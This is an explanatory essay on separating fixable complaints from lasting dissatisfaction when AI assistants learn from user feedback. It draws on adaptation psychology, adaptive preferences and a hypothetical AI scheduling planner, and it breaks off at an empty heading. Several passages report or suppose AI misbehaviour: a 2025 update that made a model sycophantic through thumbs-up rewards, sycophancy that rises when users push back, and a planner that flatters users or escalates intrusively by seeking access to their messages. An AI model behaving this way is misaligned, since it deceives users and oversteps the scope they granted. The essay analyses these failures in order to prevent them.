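# Telling Fixable Complaints from Persistent Human Dissatisfaction in AI Systems That Learn from Feedback

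## Why some dissatisfaction remains whatever an AI does

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's ratings, comparisons and comments, using them to make some kinds of answers more likely and others less likely. Some of this feedback will always be complaints, because people get used to improvements, raise their standards and can nearly always think of something better. A developer who wants an assistant to serve people well therefore has to distinguish complaints that a change would permanently resolve from dissatisfaction that would remain after any available change. No established method covers that whole task. Parts of it rest on evidence about AI systems, but larger parts rest on psychology and statistics developed without AI in mind.

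In a hypothetical case, an assistant plans the workdays of 10,000 people and asks each of them once a week how things are going. In a typical week, 1,200 of them (12%) complain, most often writing "I have no time". Some write this because the assistant scatters their meetings across the day and leaves no gap long enough to use. Others write the same words but would fill any hour the assistant gave them.

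A complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction the system receives, such as a low rating, a critical message or a bad survey answer. It is fixable if an available and acceptable remedy would lastingly reduce its cause. This excludes remedies that nobody has yet and relief that wears off in a month. The developer's own rules partly determine what counts as acceptable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an assistant to keep to the scope it has agreed with the user, even when a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. For example, the assistant may advise someone about a difficult colleague but may not message the colleague unprompted. By that standard, an AI planner that frees up time by quietly declining the boss's meetings has not found an acceptable remedy, unless the user told it to decline them.

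### How complaints reach the model

OpenAI gave a fairly plain account of the machinery after a product launch went wrong. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company takes a pre-trained model, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then runs reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like it. In simplified form the total score is a weighted sum,

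R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is one signal and each w its weight. Adding a term changes how much all the others count, even if the new term is sensible in itself.

That seems to be roughly what happened in April 2025. OpenAI added a signal built from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company believes that this and other changes in the same update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Anthropic defines sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The small number of users who tried the model before launch had liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days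 later.

A drop in complaints can mislead just as approval can, since an assistant can get fewer thumbs-down simply by agreeing with people. People also don't always know at the time how a conversation has affected them. The Decoder reported in *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* that Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found rare cases of chats that undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people at first rated the chats positively.

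Complaints may also sway a model within a single conversation, without any training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of those where the user did not. This was not an experiment, and some of the gap may come from the topics, because people pushed back most over relationships, where the model may have been more sycophantic for other reasons too. Anthropic used the ways people push back to build artificial training scenarios. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Users' objections therefore shaped the training, although it used no user ratings. The next model, Opus 4.7,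 showed half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy on relationship questions, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new data.

The developer could add the planning assistant's weekly survey to the weighted sum, along with a program's guess at someone's mood from the wording of a message. Both would have the same weakness as the thumbs buttons. They record how a person feels or chooses to answer at one moment, but the developer wants to know whether the person is better off.

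### What the developers say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both now publicly reject momentary approval as a measure of success. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for, and promises to better measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), published as it prepared to test advertisements, OpenAI repeated that it does not optimise for time spent. Anthropic calls protecting users' wellbeing "a core priority" and warns that telling people what they want to hear may jeopardise their long-term wellbeing.

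OpenAI pays attention to whether people come back to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, and takes it as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* includes frequency of return among the engagement measures that do not necessarily reflect helpfulness. Anthropic's caution seems right, at least for the planner, because an assistant that kept rearranging people's calendars would make them come back every morning to check what had changed.

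The *Model Spec* compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely push back when a request runs against the user's interests, but then respects the user's decision. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision that added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A planner would need similar guidance, because sometimes the honest reply to "I have no time" is that no schedule will help.

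Neither OpenAI's August 2025 post nor Anthropic's guidance study gives a figure for how much dissatisfaction a good assistant should expect to hear. The assistant cannot be the cause of all of it. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab who studied emotional engagement with ChatGPT found that its effects vary with how people choose to use the system and with their personal circumstances. Further progress on how much dissatisfaction to expect requires psychology.

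### Getting used to things

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the emotional effect of a change as a person gets used to it. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell coined the term "hedonic treadmill" for this idea in their 1971 essay "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society". Expectations rise along with circumstances, so a person's life can improve without leaving her more satisfied for long. Suppose the planner frees an hour of the worker's Friday afternoons. She is delighted in the first week and used to it by the tenth, though she would still notice if the hour disappeared. Adaptation changes the level from which she judges her week, but it doesn't necessarily make her less sensitive to the next change, good or bad.

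According to set-point theory, people return to a certain level of wellbeing, called a set point, after good or bad events. Brickman and Campbell implied that this level is neutral and the same for everyone. Later psychologists allowed it to differ between people and sometimes to move, and they found that people adapt to some hardships much less than to others. The theory describes how people feel, which is an unreliable guide to whether they complain. It gives a reason to expect some complaints to come back after a remedy, but no way to calculate how many.

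*Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI* (Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra, 2025) argues that users' satisfaction with AI products follows a logarithmic curve, on which each further gain takes a larger improvement than the one before, because people soon treat a new capability as the least they expect. In this account, excitement gives way to declining returns and then to a plateau, with occasional revivals when something new arrives. This is a perspective paper, so the curve is best read as a hypothesis, though it fits the common experience of finding software slow that seemed astonishing a year earlier.

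### People asked how things could differ imagine them better

Adaptation concerns how an improvement feels after a while. In *Things could be better*, Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery (2022) describe a tendency that may be at work before anything has changed. They found it while testing a different idea, that things seem bad when people can easily imagine them better, and their results did not support that idea.

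The researchers began by asking 91 people to list things they regularly think about or deal with, which yielded 52 items such as "your phone", "people" and "the economy". In the first of the eight main studies, 243 other people each described how six randomly chosen items could be different and rated each imagined change from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The average rating was above zero for all 52 items, and 90% of participants gave positive ratings on average. Pets scored highest for how good they already are, but people still wanted them to be healthier, more patient about food, able to talk or, in one case, immortal.

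Most of the remaining studies tested other explanations for the effect. One was that people hear "different" as a polite word for "better", and a slight majority of the 169 people asked about this did. So the researchers asked another 158 people how things could be "better or worse", or "worse or better", and got virtually identical ratings. To check whether the effect depended on odd survey questions, they asked 154 people to list recent thoughts about how something could be better or worse, and two thirds of the thoughts were about how it could be better. Among 250 people who also filled in psychological questionnaires, depression and anxiety made no difference. The pattern held for every item with 95 Polish participants answering in English and with 307 people in China answering in Mandarin.

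In the last study, 187 people each listed ways that things could be better, worse or just different, depending on their group, and could earn a small bonus for listing more than average. Those assigned to "better" listed about 5, against 5.5 for each of the other two groups. Improvements seem slightly harder to think of, but people still think of them by default.

None of this shows that people are unhappy. Participants rated most of the items as good, with a few exceptions such as news and politics, and they most often rated the likelihood of their imagined improvements as zero. The surveys were also paid and invited them to speculate. People can wish something were better without having a complaint about it, so the 90% doesn't directly measure how many of the planner's 10,000 users will complain in a given week.

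An assistant that keeps asking "How are things?" may keep hearing about possible improvements, because the question is open and people readily think of ways things could be better. Making things better may not stop the suggestions. In the bonus study, Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery found that people imagined as many improvements for good things as for bad ones. In two others, the one on everyday thoughts and the one in Mandarin, people thought more about improving things they already considered good. Some of the other studies leaned the opposite way, and the researchers do not know why. They suggest that the habit of imagining improvements might drive the hedonic treadmill, but this is a conjecture because they did not follow anyone through an actual improvement to see what happened next.

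Zero complaints is therefore a poor target for the planner. Good scheduling probably cannot eliminate all complaints, but the developer could do so by dropping the survey, putting the complaint form three menus deep, or letting the assistant flatter people until objecting feels rude. Training that rewards the absence of complaints rewards these tactics at least as much as it rewards a better working day.

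### Two errors

One error is to keep trying to fix dissatisfaction that no remedy can resolve. For example, a planner moves a worker's meetings, but she fills every hour it frees and still has no time. It adds reminders to take breaks, then a daily check-in, then requests access to her messages, until the help itself takes up part of her day. This is escalation, in which interventions become stronger, more frequent or more intrusive because the earlier ones did not end the complaints. Without some rule for stopping, the interventions can keep intensifying.

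The opposite error is to dismiss a complaint about a problem that somebody could have fixed. For example, a worker whose meetings really are badly scattered complains about it four weeks in a row, and the system classifies him as someone who is never satisfied. From then on it discounts his complaints, giving them less weight in training or in deciding whether to act. The idea that people always want more makes this mistake tempting, but it applies equally to every complaint, so it cannot help determine whether a particular one has a cause worth fixing.

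An AI that becomes more willing to act on complaints will neglect fewer fixable ones but chase more that it can't fix, and becoming less willing has the opposite effect. Only better information about which complaints are fixable reduces both errors. Chasing is easier for a developer to catch because it leaves a record of interventions. Neglect can look like success, because people whose complaints get no response may stop answering the survey, which lowers the complaint count.

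### The rate a developer can count and the floor it must infer

The normal complaint rate is the share of people in a comparable group who complain in a given period under present conditions. For the planner's users it is 12% a week, assuming the typical week really is typical. Anyone with the survey answers can work it out. "Normal" here means usual, not acceptable. If every employer in the group overloads its staff, the normal rate will be high, but the overload is still a real problem.

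The complaint floor is the rate that would remain after the best available acceptable remedies. The survey cannot measure it because those remedies have not been applied. If the planner's floor is 11%, then 1,100 of the 1,200 weekly complaints would persist, and the developer should expect to remove at most 100. If the floor is 4%, acceptable remedies could remove 800. The survey would show the same 12% in both cases, and more counting would only make that figure more precise. To estimate the floor, the developer has to try remedies and compare the outcome with what would have happened without them, or reason from similar cases where someone has already done this.

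A defect that nobody has repaired can produce a steady rate of complaints for years, and people may come to mistake that rate for the way users are. The floor on dissatisfaction also depends on the remedies available at the time. If the planner's users let it decline meetings on their behalf, which was previously out of bounds, the floor could drop even though the users were no easier to please.

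## Sorting complaints before discounting any

Before the developer counts the complaints, a person or a program has to read and classify them. The planner's 1,200 weekly complaints may come from people who want their meetings moved, people who want a kind word, and one or two people whose schedules are making them ill. Discounting all 1,200 equally would give less weight to the people who are ill, too. The procedure described here sorts complaints by purpose and subject, then takes out those that nobody should discount. It draws on psychology and philosophy and has not been tested on an AI system.

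### What the complaint is for

In *Complaints and complaining* (1996), the psychologist Robin Kowalski defined complaints as expressions of dissatisfaction, felt or not, that people make to vent emotion or achieve a psychological or social goal. In her model, people have one threshold for becoming dissatisfied and another for complaining, which they cross when they expect complaining to be useful. People can therefore be miserable without complaining, or complain while content. Kowalski gives the example of people who grumble about a new job offer so that others will hear about it. Saying "I have no time" can likewise be a modest way to tell people that one is in demand.

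Kowalski, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *Everyday Complaining Versus Retail Complaining*, asked two online samples, of 215 and 238 people, how often various motives lay behind their everyday complaints. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently), venting was the most frequent motive in both samples, averaging 3.75 and 3.56. Changing a situation averaged 3.0, getting an explanation and promoting fairness slightly less, and winning sympathy about 2.4. People may have described their own motives flatteringly, since they also thought their own complaints more genuine than other people's. Still, wanting something changed seems to be a common reason for complaining, though not the most common.

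Complaining may also bring relief by itself. On a five-point scale, people in the first sample recalled their dissatisfaction falling from 3.35 before an everyday complaint to 2.53 after it, and their relief rising from 1.51 to 2.82. If the planner happened to move a meeting the same afternoon, it would record a complaint, a remedy and a happier user, even though the remedy may not have caused the improvement.

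When people complain to each other, their choice of listener gives some clue to their purpose. In the first sample, 44% complained about everyday life mostly to their partner and 22% mostly to a friend. Asked why they chose that person, they mentioned closeness or who was around, and fewer than 1% said the listener could change anything. An AI assistant is always around, as a partner might be, but it can also rearrange a user's week, so the user's choice to complain to it reveals little about what they wanted.

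Two people might write "I have no time" on the same Friday. One is an accountant with five meetings spread over each day, who hopes the planner will do something about them. The other is a teacher at the end of exam season who knows why she is busy and expects it to pass. A planner that guessed from the wording alone would have to treat them identically, but it could instead ask, "Would you like me to change something, or has it just been a hard week?" The accountant would ask for a change and the teacher probably wouldn't.

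The answer shows what kind of reply the person wants, but not whether the complaint is fixable, because someone who only wants to vent about scattered meetings still has scattered meetings. A developer who deleted every complaint labelled "venting" would also delete reports of real defects. It would help to ask the accountant a second question, about which hour she would most like back. If she names the half-hour gap between two morning meetings, the planner can try closing that gap. If she says that any free hour would just fill up, a better schedule seems less likely to help, although she is guessing and may be wrong.

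Some people will answer "both", and some won't answer. Asking 1,200 people a week to explain themselves would become a nuisance, so the planner should ask only when the answer would change what it does next. If it gets no answer, it can suggest a change and leave the calendar as it is until the person accepts.

Venting is as valid a use of the complaint channel as any other. Cardiff University's *We Should Complain* defends complaining as a source of pleasures, including bonding, mourning and protest, and a complaint can serve several of these at once. The teacher may have wanted only to be heard, in which case an assistant that responds by reorganising her Monday has misunderstood her.

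### What the complaint is about

The psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs runs from food and safety through belonging and esteem to self-actualisation, the full use of one's abilities. In 1965 Maslow applied it to complaints at work. His chapter *On Low Grumbles, High Grumbles, and Metagrumbles* proposes that where people's complaints fall in the hierarchy can measure the health of an organisation, especially with a large enough sample.

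Low grumbles are about basic needs, such as warmth, rest and physical safety. High grumbles are about esteem, such as wanting credit for one's work or some say in how to do it. Metagrumbles are about things beyond the complainer's own needs, such as truth, justice and efficiency. Maslow had studied Non-Linear Systems, a company that deliberately based its management on trust in its employees. According to Bay Path University's *Maslow*, he believed that employees whose basic needs are met will still complain when they notice inefficiency and mismanagement, but at a higher level.

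Abraham Maslow advised managers to expect complaints to shift toward higher needs rather than stop. He thought it a very good sign when citizens complained that the rose gardens in public parks were badly kept, because people who are cold or frightened complain about that instead.

For the planner, a flat complaint rate can hide a real improvement. Suppose that 700 of the 1,200 weekly complaints in January are about missed lunches and late finishes. By June only 150 are, but the total is still 1,200 because more people now object to pointless meetings. A developer watching only the total would conclude that the planner had achieved nothing. Maslow would see the change as progress, and he would probably be right, unless the people who missed their lunches had left the company.

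The evidence for Maslow's hierarchy is weak. Researchers tested it on a large, representative sample in Mexico and rejected all four of the assumptions they examined. People did not satisfy their needs in Maslow's order, and that order was not the best path to wellbeing. A need's place in the hierarchy did not match how much it contributed to wellbeing, and income did not play the role in satisfying needs that people usually assume. Love, belonging and esteem mattered a good deal, which fits poorly with a scheme that places them after more basic needs. Maslow's own chapter also gives reason for caution, because part of it seems to rank tastes more than needs. He claims there that people at the lowest levels enjoy cruel humour and cannot understand the gentler, philosophical humour he associates with Abraham Lincoln.

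The developer can use the three levels to label what people are complaining about without believing that anyone moves from one level to the next. The developer should not use them to set priorities. A complaint that a manager falsifies safety records is more urgent than a complaint that the office is chilly, even though the first is a metagrumble and the second is a low grumble. A metagrumble also doesn't prove that people's lower needs are met, since hungry people can care about justice too.

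### Complaints that nobody should discount

Complaints that report danger, injury, violated rights or unfair treatment should skip both the statistical process and the questions about purpose. If a delivery driver writes that he nearly fell asleep at the wheel on the planner's ten-hour route, it would be callous to ask him whether he wants a solution or sympathy.

The case for this exemption is moral, not experimental. A driver who reports the near-accident is expressing a feeling, but he is also claiming that something happened and relying on a standard most people accept, that a work schedule shouldn't put the worker's life at risk. Somebody can check whether the route was as long as he says and whether he had a break, and the answer doesn't depend on his mood or on how many other drivers complain.

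The usual reasons for discounting a complaint therefore don't apply to hazards. Frequent complaints about lukewarm coffee may suggest that people like to complain about coffee, but when reports of exhausted driving are common, more drivers are in danger. A complaint about a hazard will also persist until someone removes the hazard, so its persistence is no reason to discount it. Getting used to ten-hour days doesn't make a driver safer, even if he stops minding them.

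Average wellbeing would hide the harm to him. If his score falls from 8 to 2 on a ten-point scale while the other 9,999 users' scores stay the same, the average drops by 0.0006. If a prettier calendar raises a hundred other users' scores by a tenth of a point each in the same week, the average goes up. An AI that aimed to raise the average would count the two changes together as an improvement, even though the man was less safe.

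Even if only wellbeing matters morally, somebody has to look at the route before trusting the survey score. Someone who holds this view could reply, with some justification, that the average is still the right measure and that the trade looks bad only because nobody has counted the possible crash. But they would be conceding that the survey leaves out the crash risk, which is what makes the complaint serious.

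A more practical worry is that the exemption will end up covering every complaint. Promoting fairness scored almost as high as changing a situation among the motives that Kowalski and colleagues measured, so people will describe many ordinary grumbles as injustices, and users may learn that the word "unsafe" gets quick attention. But the developer still checks exempt complaints before acting on them. To decide whether a complaint is exempt, the developer can ask whether somebody would owe the complainer a remedy if her account were true, regardless of how she feels about it. "It's unfair that my meetings are boring" fails this test, while "part-timers always get the night shifts" passes, and the next step is to look at the rota. If the rota shows an even split, the developer tells her so and sorts the complaint in the ordinary way, because she may still have a good reason to be unhappy with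 her shifts.

The planner should not be the only judge of these cases, since it may have drawn up the rota. A person with access to the records and the authority to change them also needs to see the complaint. This takes staff time, some of which will be spent on false alarms, but it seems worthwhile when the alternative is a rule that makes a hazard easier to ignore the longer it lasts.

### When people stop complaining

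The discussion so far covers only the complaints people make, but many dissatisfied people make none. Kowalski and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of dissatisfied consumers did not complain to the company. When they asked their own participants what kept them from complaining in everyday life, people often chose wanting to be optimistic, not wanting to seem like a complainer, and believing that complaining achieves nothing. A worker who suspects that her employer reads the survey has good reason to worry about her reputation, even if she has no need to spare the planner's feelings.

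That worker knows she is dissatisfied, and a private question from someone she trusts might get her to say so. Philosophers have described a harder case, in which the dissatisfaction goes away although the bad conditions remain. They call the result an adaptive preference. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the typical case as scaling back our desires to fit what is probable, or at least possible.

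Jon Elster gave the idea its best-known form in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that for Elster this happens unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster objects that such a preference isn't really the person's own. It differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, which is sometimes wise.

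The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects for a different reason. He argues that happiness is a bad measure of how well a person's life is going, because someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can score high on it if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen would look at her capabilities, meaning what she is able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum, who also developed this approach, drew up a list of central capabilities. She treats it as a warning sign when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit keeps people from wanting something on the list.

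Adaptive preferences resemble hedonic adaptation, except that a person's wants change as well as her feelings. Suppose a warehouse supervisor has scheduled work over the team's lunch break for two years. In the first months a fifth of the team complains every week, and by the second year hardly anyone does. They may have found a better time to eat, given up on the survey, or stopped thinking of lunch as something people get. The planner's dashboard would show the same decline in all three cases, and a model rewarded for low complaint rates would learn that scheduling work over lunch is acceptable if it continues for long enough.

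Evidence is mixed on how often people adapt their preferences to deprivation. The philosopher Serene Khader discusses real groups of women with adaptive preferences, and Tania Burchardt found signs of adaptation in a study that followed British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. But Robeyns quotes David Clark's judgement, from development studies, that the evidence "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument" and is hard to interpret. For a developer, then, silence is weak evidence of satisfaction and no evidence of hidden misery.

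Records of what happens to people can point to problems they don't report. If two teams have equally bad calendars, but 15% of one team complains each week and only 2% of the other does, the developer has a reason to talk to the quiet team. Robeyns similarly suggests checking large datasets for systematic differences in preferences by characteristics such as class, caste or gender. She warns that this can reveal adaptation without always showing how to remove it from the data. The developer could not, for example, just add 13 percentage points to the quiet team's complaint rate, because some of its members may not mind their calendars.

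### The danger of knowing better

One objection is that this invites paternalism. If an AI may conclude that people are content only because they have adapted, nothing they say can count against that conclusion. When a worker tells the planner she is happy with her hours, the planner can treat her answer as further evidence that she has adapted. Mozaffar Qizilbash raises the general problem in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*. Some theories identify wellbeing with the satisfaction of desires and deal with adaptation by counting only desires that meet stricter requirements. Qizilbash argues that this makes policymakers more likely to override people's actual desires.

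Khader takes the danger seriously but still thinks outsiders can sometimes help. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed under conditions bad for her flourishing, and that we don't think she would have formed under better ones. This is much narrower than "a preference the planner disagrees with". Khader also lists mistakes people make when looking for adaptive preferences, and each can happen in an office. An observer may mistake a practical constraint for a psychological quirk, as when a man never asks for shorter hours because he needs the overtime pay. The observer may miss a trade-off, such as a mother working through lunch so she can collect her son at three. Observers can also easily fail to recognise a good life that looks unfamiliar, like that of a programmer who does his best work at midnight and sleeps until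 ten.

Her remedy is for anyone who suspects an adaptive preference to talk with the people who hold it. Together they first try to find out how it affects those people's basic flourishing, and if the suspicion holds up, they look for a strategy. Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also favor deliberation, though Sunstein allows some restrictions that promote people's autonomy. A related proposal sets requirements for the options people have but lets them choose freely among those options. Under it, the supervisor must offer a real lunch break, and anyone who then prefers to work through it may do so.

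These replies answer most of the objection when the intervention is a conversation or a new option. They are less reassuring when one party to the conversation is an AI that talks to 10,000 people, remembers what they said and may be persuasive. A planner that brought up lunch every week until people agreed would not really be deliberating with them. Khader was also writing about poor and oppressed women in the global South. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* thinks her arguments should apply equally to other contexts of oppression and deprivation, but most people with a full calendar are not oppressed or deprived.

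A suspicion should therefore allow the planner to ask a question and perhaps make an offer. It could tell the warehouse team once that it can protect half an hour at noon, and accept their answer. If the records suggest that the supervisor is breaking the law, the matter should be treated like the exempt complaints even though nobody has complained, and a person should look into it.

### Five complaints sorted

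The table applies the procedure to five invented messages from the planner's users. A complaint marked "open to discount" keeps its full weight unless later evidence justifies giving it less.

| Complaint | What the person wants | What it is about | Open to discount? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no time." (accountant with scattered meetings) | A change, as she confirms when asked | Control over her own day: high grumble | Yes | Offer to group the meetings, then see whether it helps |
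| "I have no time." (teacher in exam season) | To vent, as she confirms when asked | Tiredness: low grumble | Yes | Acknowledge it, leave the calendar alone and keep the complaint in the count |
| "We spend every Thursday on a report nobody reads." | Probably a change; ask | Waste: metagrumble | Yes | Say that the planner can't cancel the report; offer to help draft a note to the manager |
| "I nearly fell asleep at the wheel on that route." | No need to ask first | Danger | No | Stop assigning the route and have a person check it the same day |
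| "Part-timers always get the night shifts. We've said so for years." | No need to ask first | Unfair treatment | No, however common or old the complaint | Have a person compare the rota with the claim and report back |

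## Which hardships people adapt to and which they do not

People adapt almost completely to some hardships, partly to others and hardly at all to a few. This contradicts the strictest form of set-point theory, which comes close to implying that everyone returns to a fixed level of wellbeing whatever happens to them. If they did, no remedy would bring lasting relief, and the planner could discount the accountant's complaint about scattered meetings along with nearly every other complaint. Psychologists and economists have tested the theory for decades, but mostly on large events such as bereavement and job loss. The main studies did not look at badly planned workdays, so applying their results to the planner's users takes some guesswork.

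### Lottery winners, accident victims and twins

*Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, is the most famous evidence for adaptation. The researchers compared 22 major lottery winners with a comparison group of 22 people who had not won and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the comparison group and took less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had predicted both results because they expected ordinary pleasures to seem dull next to the win and the pleasures that money buys to wear off with use.

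Brickman and colleagues found that the accident victims were significantly less happy than the comparison group, as Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* People often wrongly cite the study as proof that the victims got their happiness back too. The confusion may come from Brickman and colleagues' next sentence, which notes that the victims still rated themselves above the middle of the scale and seemed less unhappy than one might expect. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, give the gap as 0.75 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the comparison group were happier than the average accident victim.

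The lottery result is weak for other reasons. With 22 people in each group, the study was more likely to miss a true gap of half a standard deviation than to detect it. The researchers also compared the groups only once, after the event, so they couldn't tell whether the groups had been equally happy before it. The groups may have differed, because life events don't happen at random. Happier people are more likely to marry, for example. A single comparison also cannot show that people returned to an earlier level of happiness, which is what the theory claims.

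The twin argument rests on better data. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen published *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, a study of several thousand middle-aged twins. Education, income, marriage, social class and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the differences in wellbeing between people, while genetic differences accounted for 44% to 52%. They then retested smaller groups after four and a half and ten years to separate the lasting part of people's scores from temporary variation. They estimated that the lasting part was close to 80% heritable, and suggested that "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller".

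The conclusion doesn't follow from the 80%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E),

where V_G is the variance (the spread in scores) that comes from genes and V_E the variance from everything else. Suppose that among the planner's users V_G is 0.8 and V_E is 0.2, so that h² is 80%. Every employer then cuts an hour from the working day, and everyone's satisfaction rises by one point for good. Since all the scores moved together, the spread is the same as before and h² is still 80%, although everybody is permanently better off. Height is a bad example for Lykken and Tellegen's purposes, because it is highly heritable and whole populations have still grown taller as children ate better.

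The 80% also covers only the lasting part of wellbeing. Luhmann and Intelisano cite an estimate that stable influences account for 52% of the variance in life satisfaction, and 80% of that is about 42% of the total variance. Across studies, heritability averages 30% to 40%. Heritability also depends on who is in the sample. If all the planner's users worked the same hours in the same office, genes would explain a larger share of the remaining differences between them, even though the office could be making them all miserable.

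### Following people before and after

To tell whether someone's life satisfaction has returned to its earlier level, researchers need to know what that level was. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked a large sample of people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. When one of them loses a job or a spouse, researchers already have that person's earlier answers.

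Richard Lucas and three colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years for *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004). Satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then moved back toward its old level, as set-point theory predicts. But on average it did not fully recover, even after people found new work. Having been unemployed before did not make a new spell of unemployment any easier.

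Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, estimates the short-run drop from unemployment in the same panel at roughly 0.6 points in the early 1990s and about half that in recent years. The German average has stayed near 7 for decades and few events move it much, so these drops are sizable by comparison.

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2006), by Andrew Clark, Lucas and two others, used twenty years of the panel and found complete adaptation to divorce, widowhood, layoff and the birth of a first child, but none to unemployment among men. A plausible explanation for the difference between layoff and unemployment is that a layoff is a single event, while unemployment is an ongoing condition. Replication Index's *Subjective Wellbeing*, a blog's summary of textbook chapters, lists income, status, structure, purpose and social contact among the things unemployed people lose, and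 adds that their wellbeing improves when they find work. Remedying a hardship can therefore help even when people don't adapt to it. In this one respect, a calendar with no usable gaps is more like unemployment than like a single bad meeting.

The studies disagree about divorce and widowhood. Lucas's 2007 review, *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, associates both with lasting changes, although he was among the researchers who reported complete adaptation to both in the German data. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* summarises his findings as showing that most widowed people largely recover in about seven years, while divorced people on average do not return to their earlier level of well-being. Luhmann and Intelisano, reviewing the wider literature, conclude that people adapt to divorce within a few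 years and to bereavement more slowly. Some of the disagreement over widowhood may be due to how long researchers follow people, since a study that ends after three years would miss a recovery that takes seven.

More data has not settled which hardships people adapt to. In *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, Groß, Haffa and Möhring (2026) analysed data on 98,224 people in Australia and Germany. Events that people partly influence, such as divorce and job loss, predicted declines in life satisfaction, while events largely outside their control, such as bereavement, had no consistent effect over two years. The analysis grouped divorce with job loss, so it cannot show whether one or both account for the decline.

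Lucas found little adaptation to disability in two national panels. One followed 679 people who became disabled, for an average of about seven years before and seven years after, and the other followed 272 for somewhat shorter periods. Their happiness dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. But Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people recover 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is, though they called their calculations illustrative. Neither study supports full recovery. According to Replication Index, people born with a disability often report higher wellbeing than people who acquire one, perhaps because they formed their goals around it from the start. If so, adaptation depends more on the chance to build new goals than on time alone.

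### Two ways to misjudge recovery

This literature gives developers weak grounds for a rule such as "wait three months and see who still complains". The psychologists Eunkook Suh, Ed Diener and Frank Fujita concluded in 1996 that most life events lose their effect in less than three months, but Luhmann and Intelisano reject that conclusion. Suh and colleagues counted the events people had been through and found that only recent ones predicted differences in wellbeing. They never checked whether any individual had returned to an earlier level.

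Even when satisfaction really does return to its starting level, people may not have adapted. People's satisfaction rises around their wedding and drifts back within a few years, which looks like complete adaptation. But in 2012 Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Lucas compared married people with similar people who had stayed single, and found that the single people's satisfaction had fallen over the same years. Marriage seems to have kept people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. Similarly, the planner's users might end a busy autumn exactly as satisfied as they began it because the planner had offset the extra work.

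Averages also hide the people who never recover and those who gain permanently. Luhmann and Intelisano report that about 20% of people in long-running panels show large, lasting changes in life satisfaction, up or down. In *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction*, Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues (2020) examined whose satisfaction varies most, using data from 12,643 Australians who had answered at least eight yearly surveys. Yearly scores had a standard deviation of 0.87 among people whose satisfaction averaged 6.5 or more, and 1.96 among the 81 people averaging below 4.5. Some of the difference may come from the scale itself, since someone who usually answers 9 has little room to go up. Still, set-point theory seems to fit contented people best, and they probably don't submit most of the complaints.

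A person can also seem stuck at a low level of wellbeing because bad things keep happening to her. The psychologists Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing proposed in 1989 that people have typical patterns of life events as well as typical levels of wellbeing, both partly shaped by personality. Groß and colleagues found that life satisfaction predicts later events that people partly influence, so satisfaction and events may affect each other. A worker who complains every month may be reporting a new problem each time, so the planner should look at what she was complaining about before it decides that she is simply a dissatisfied person.

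### Why some effects fade and others stay

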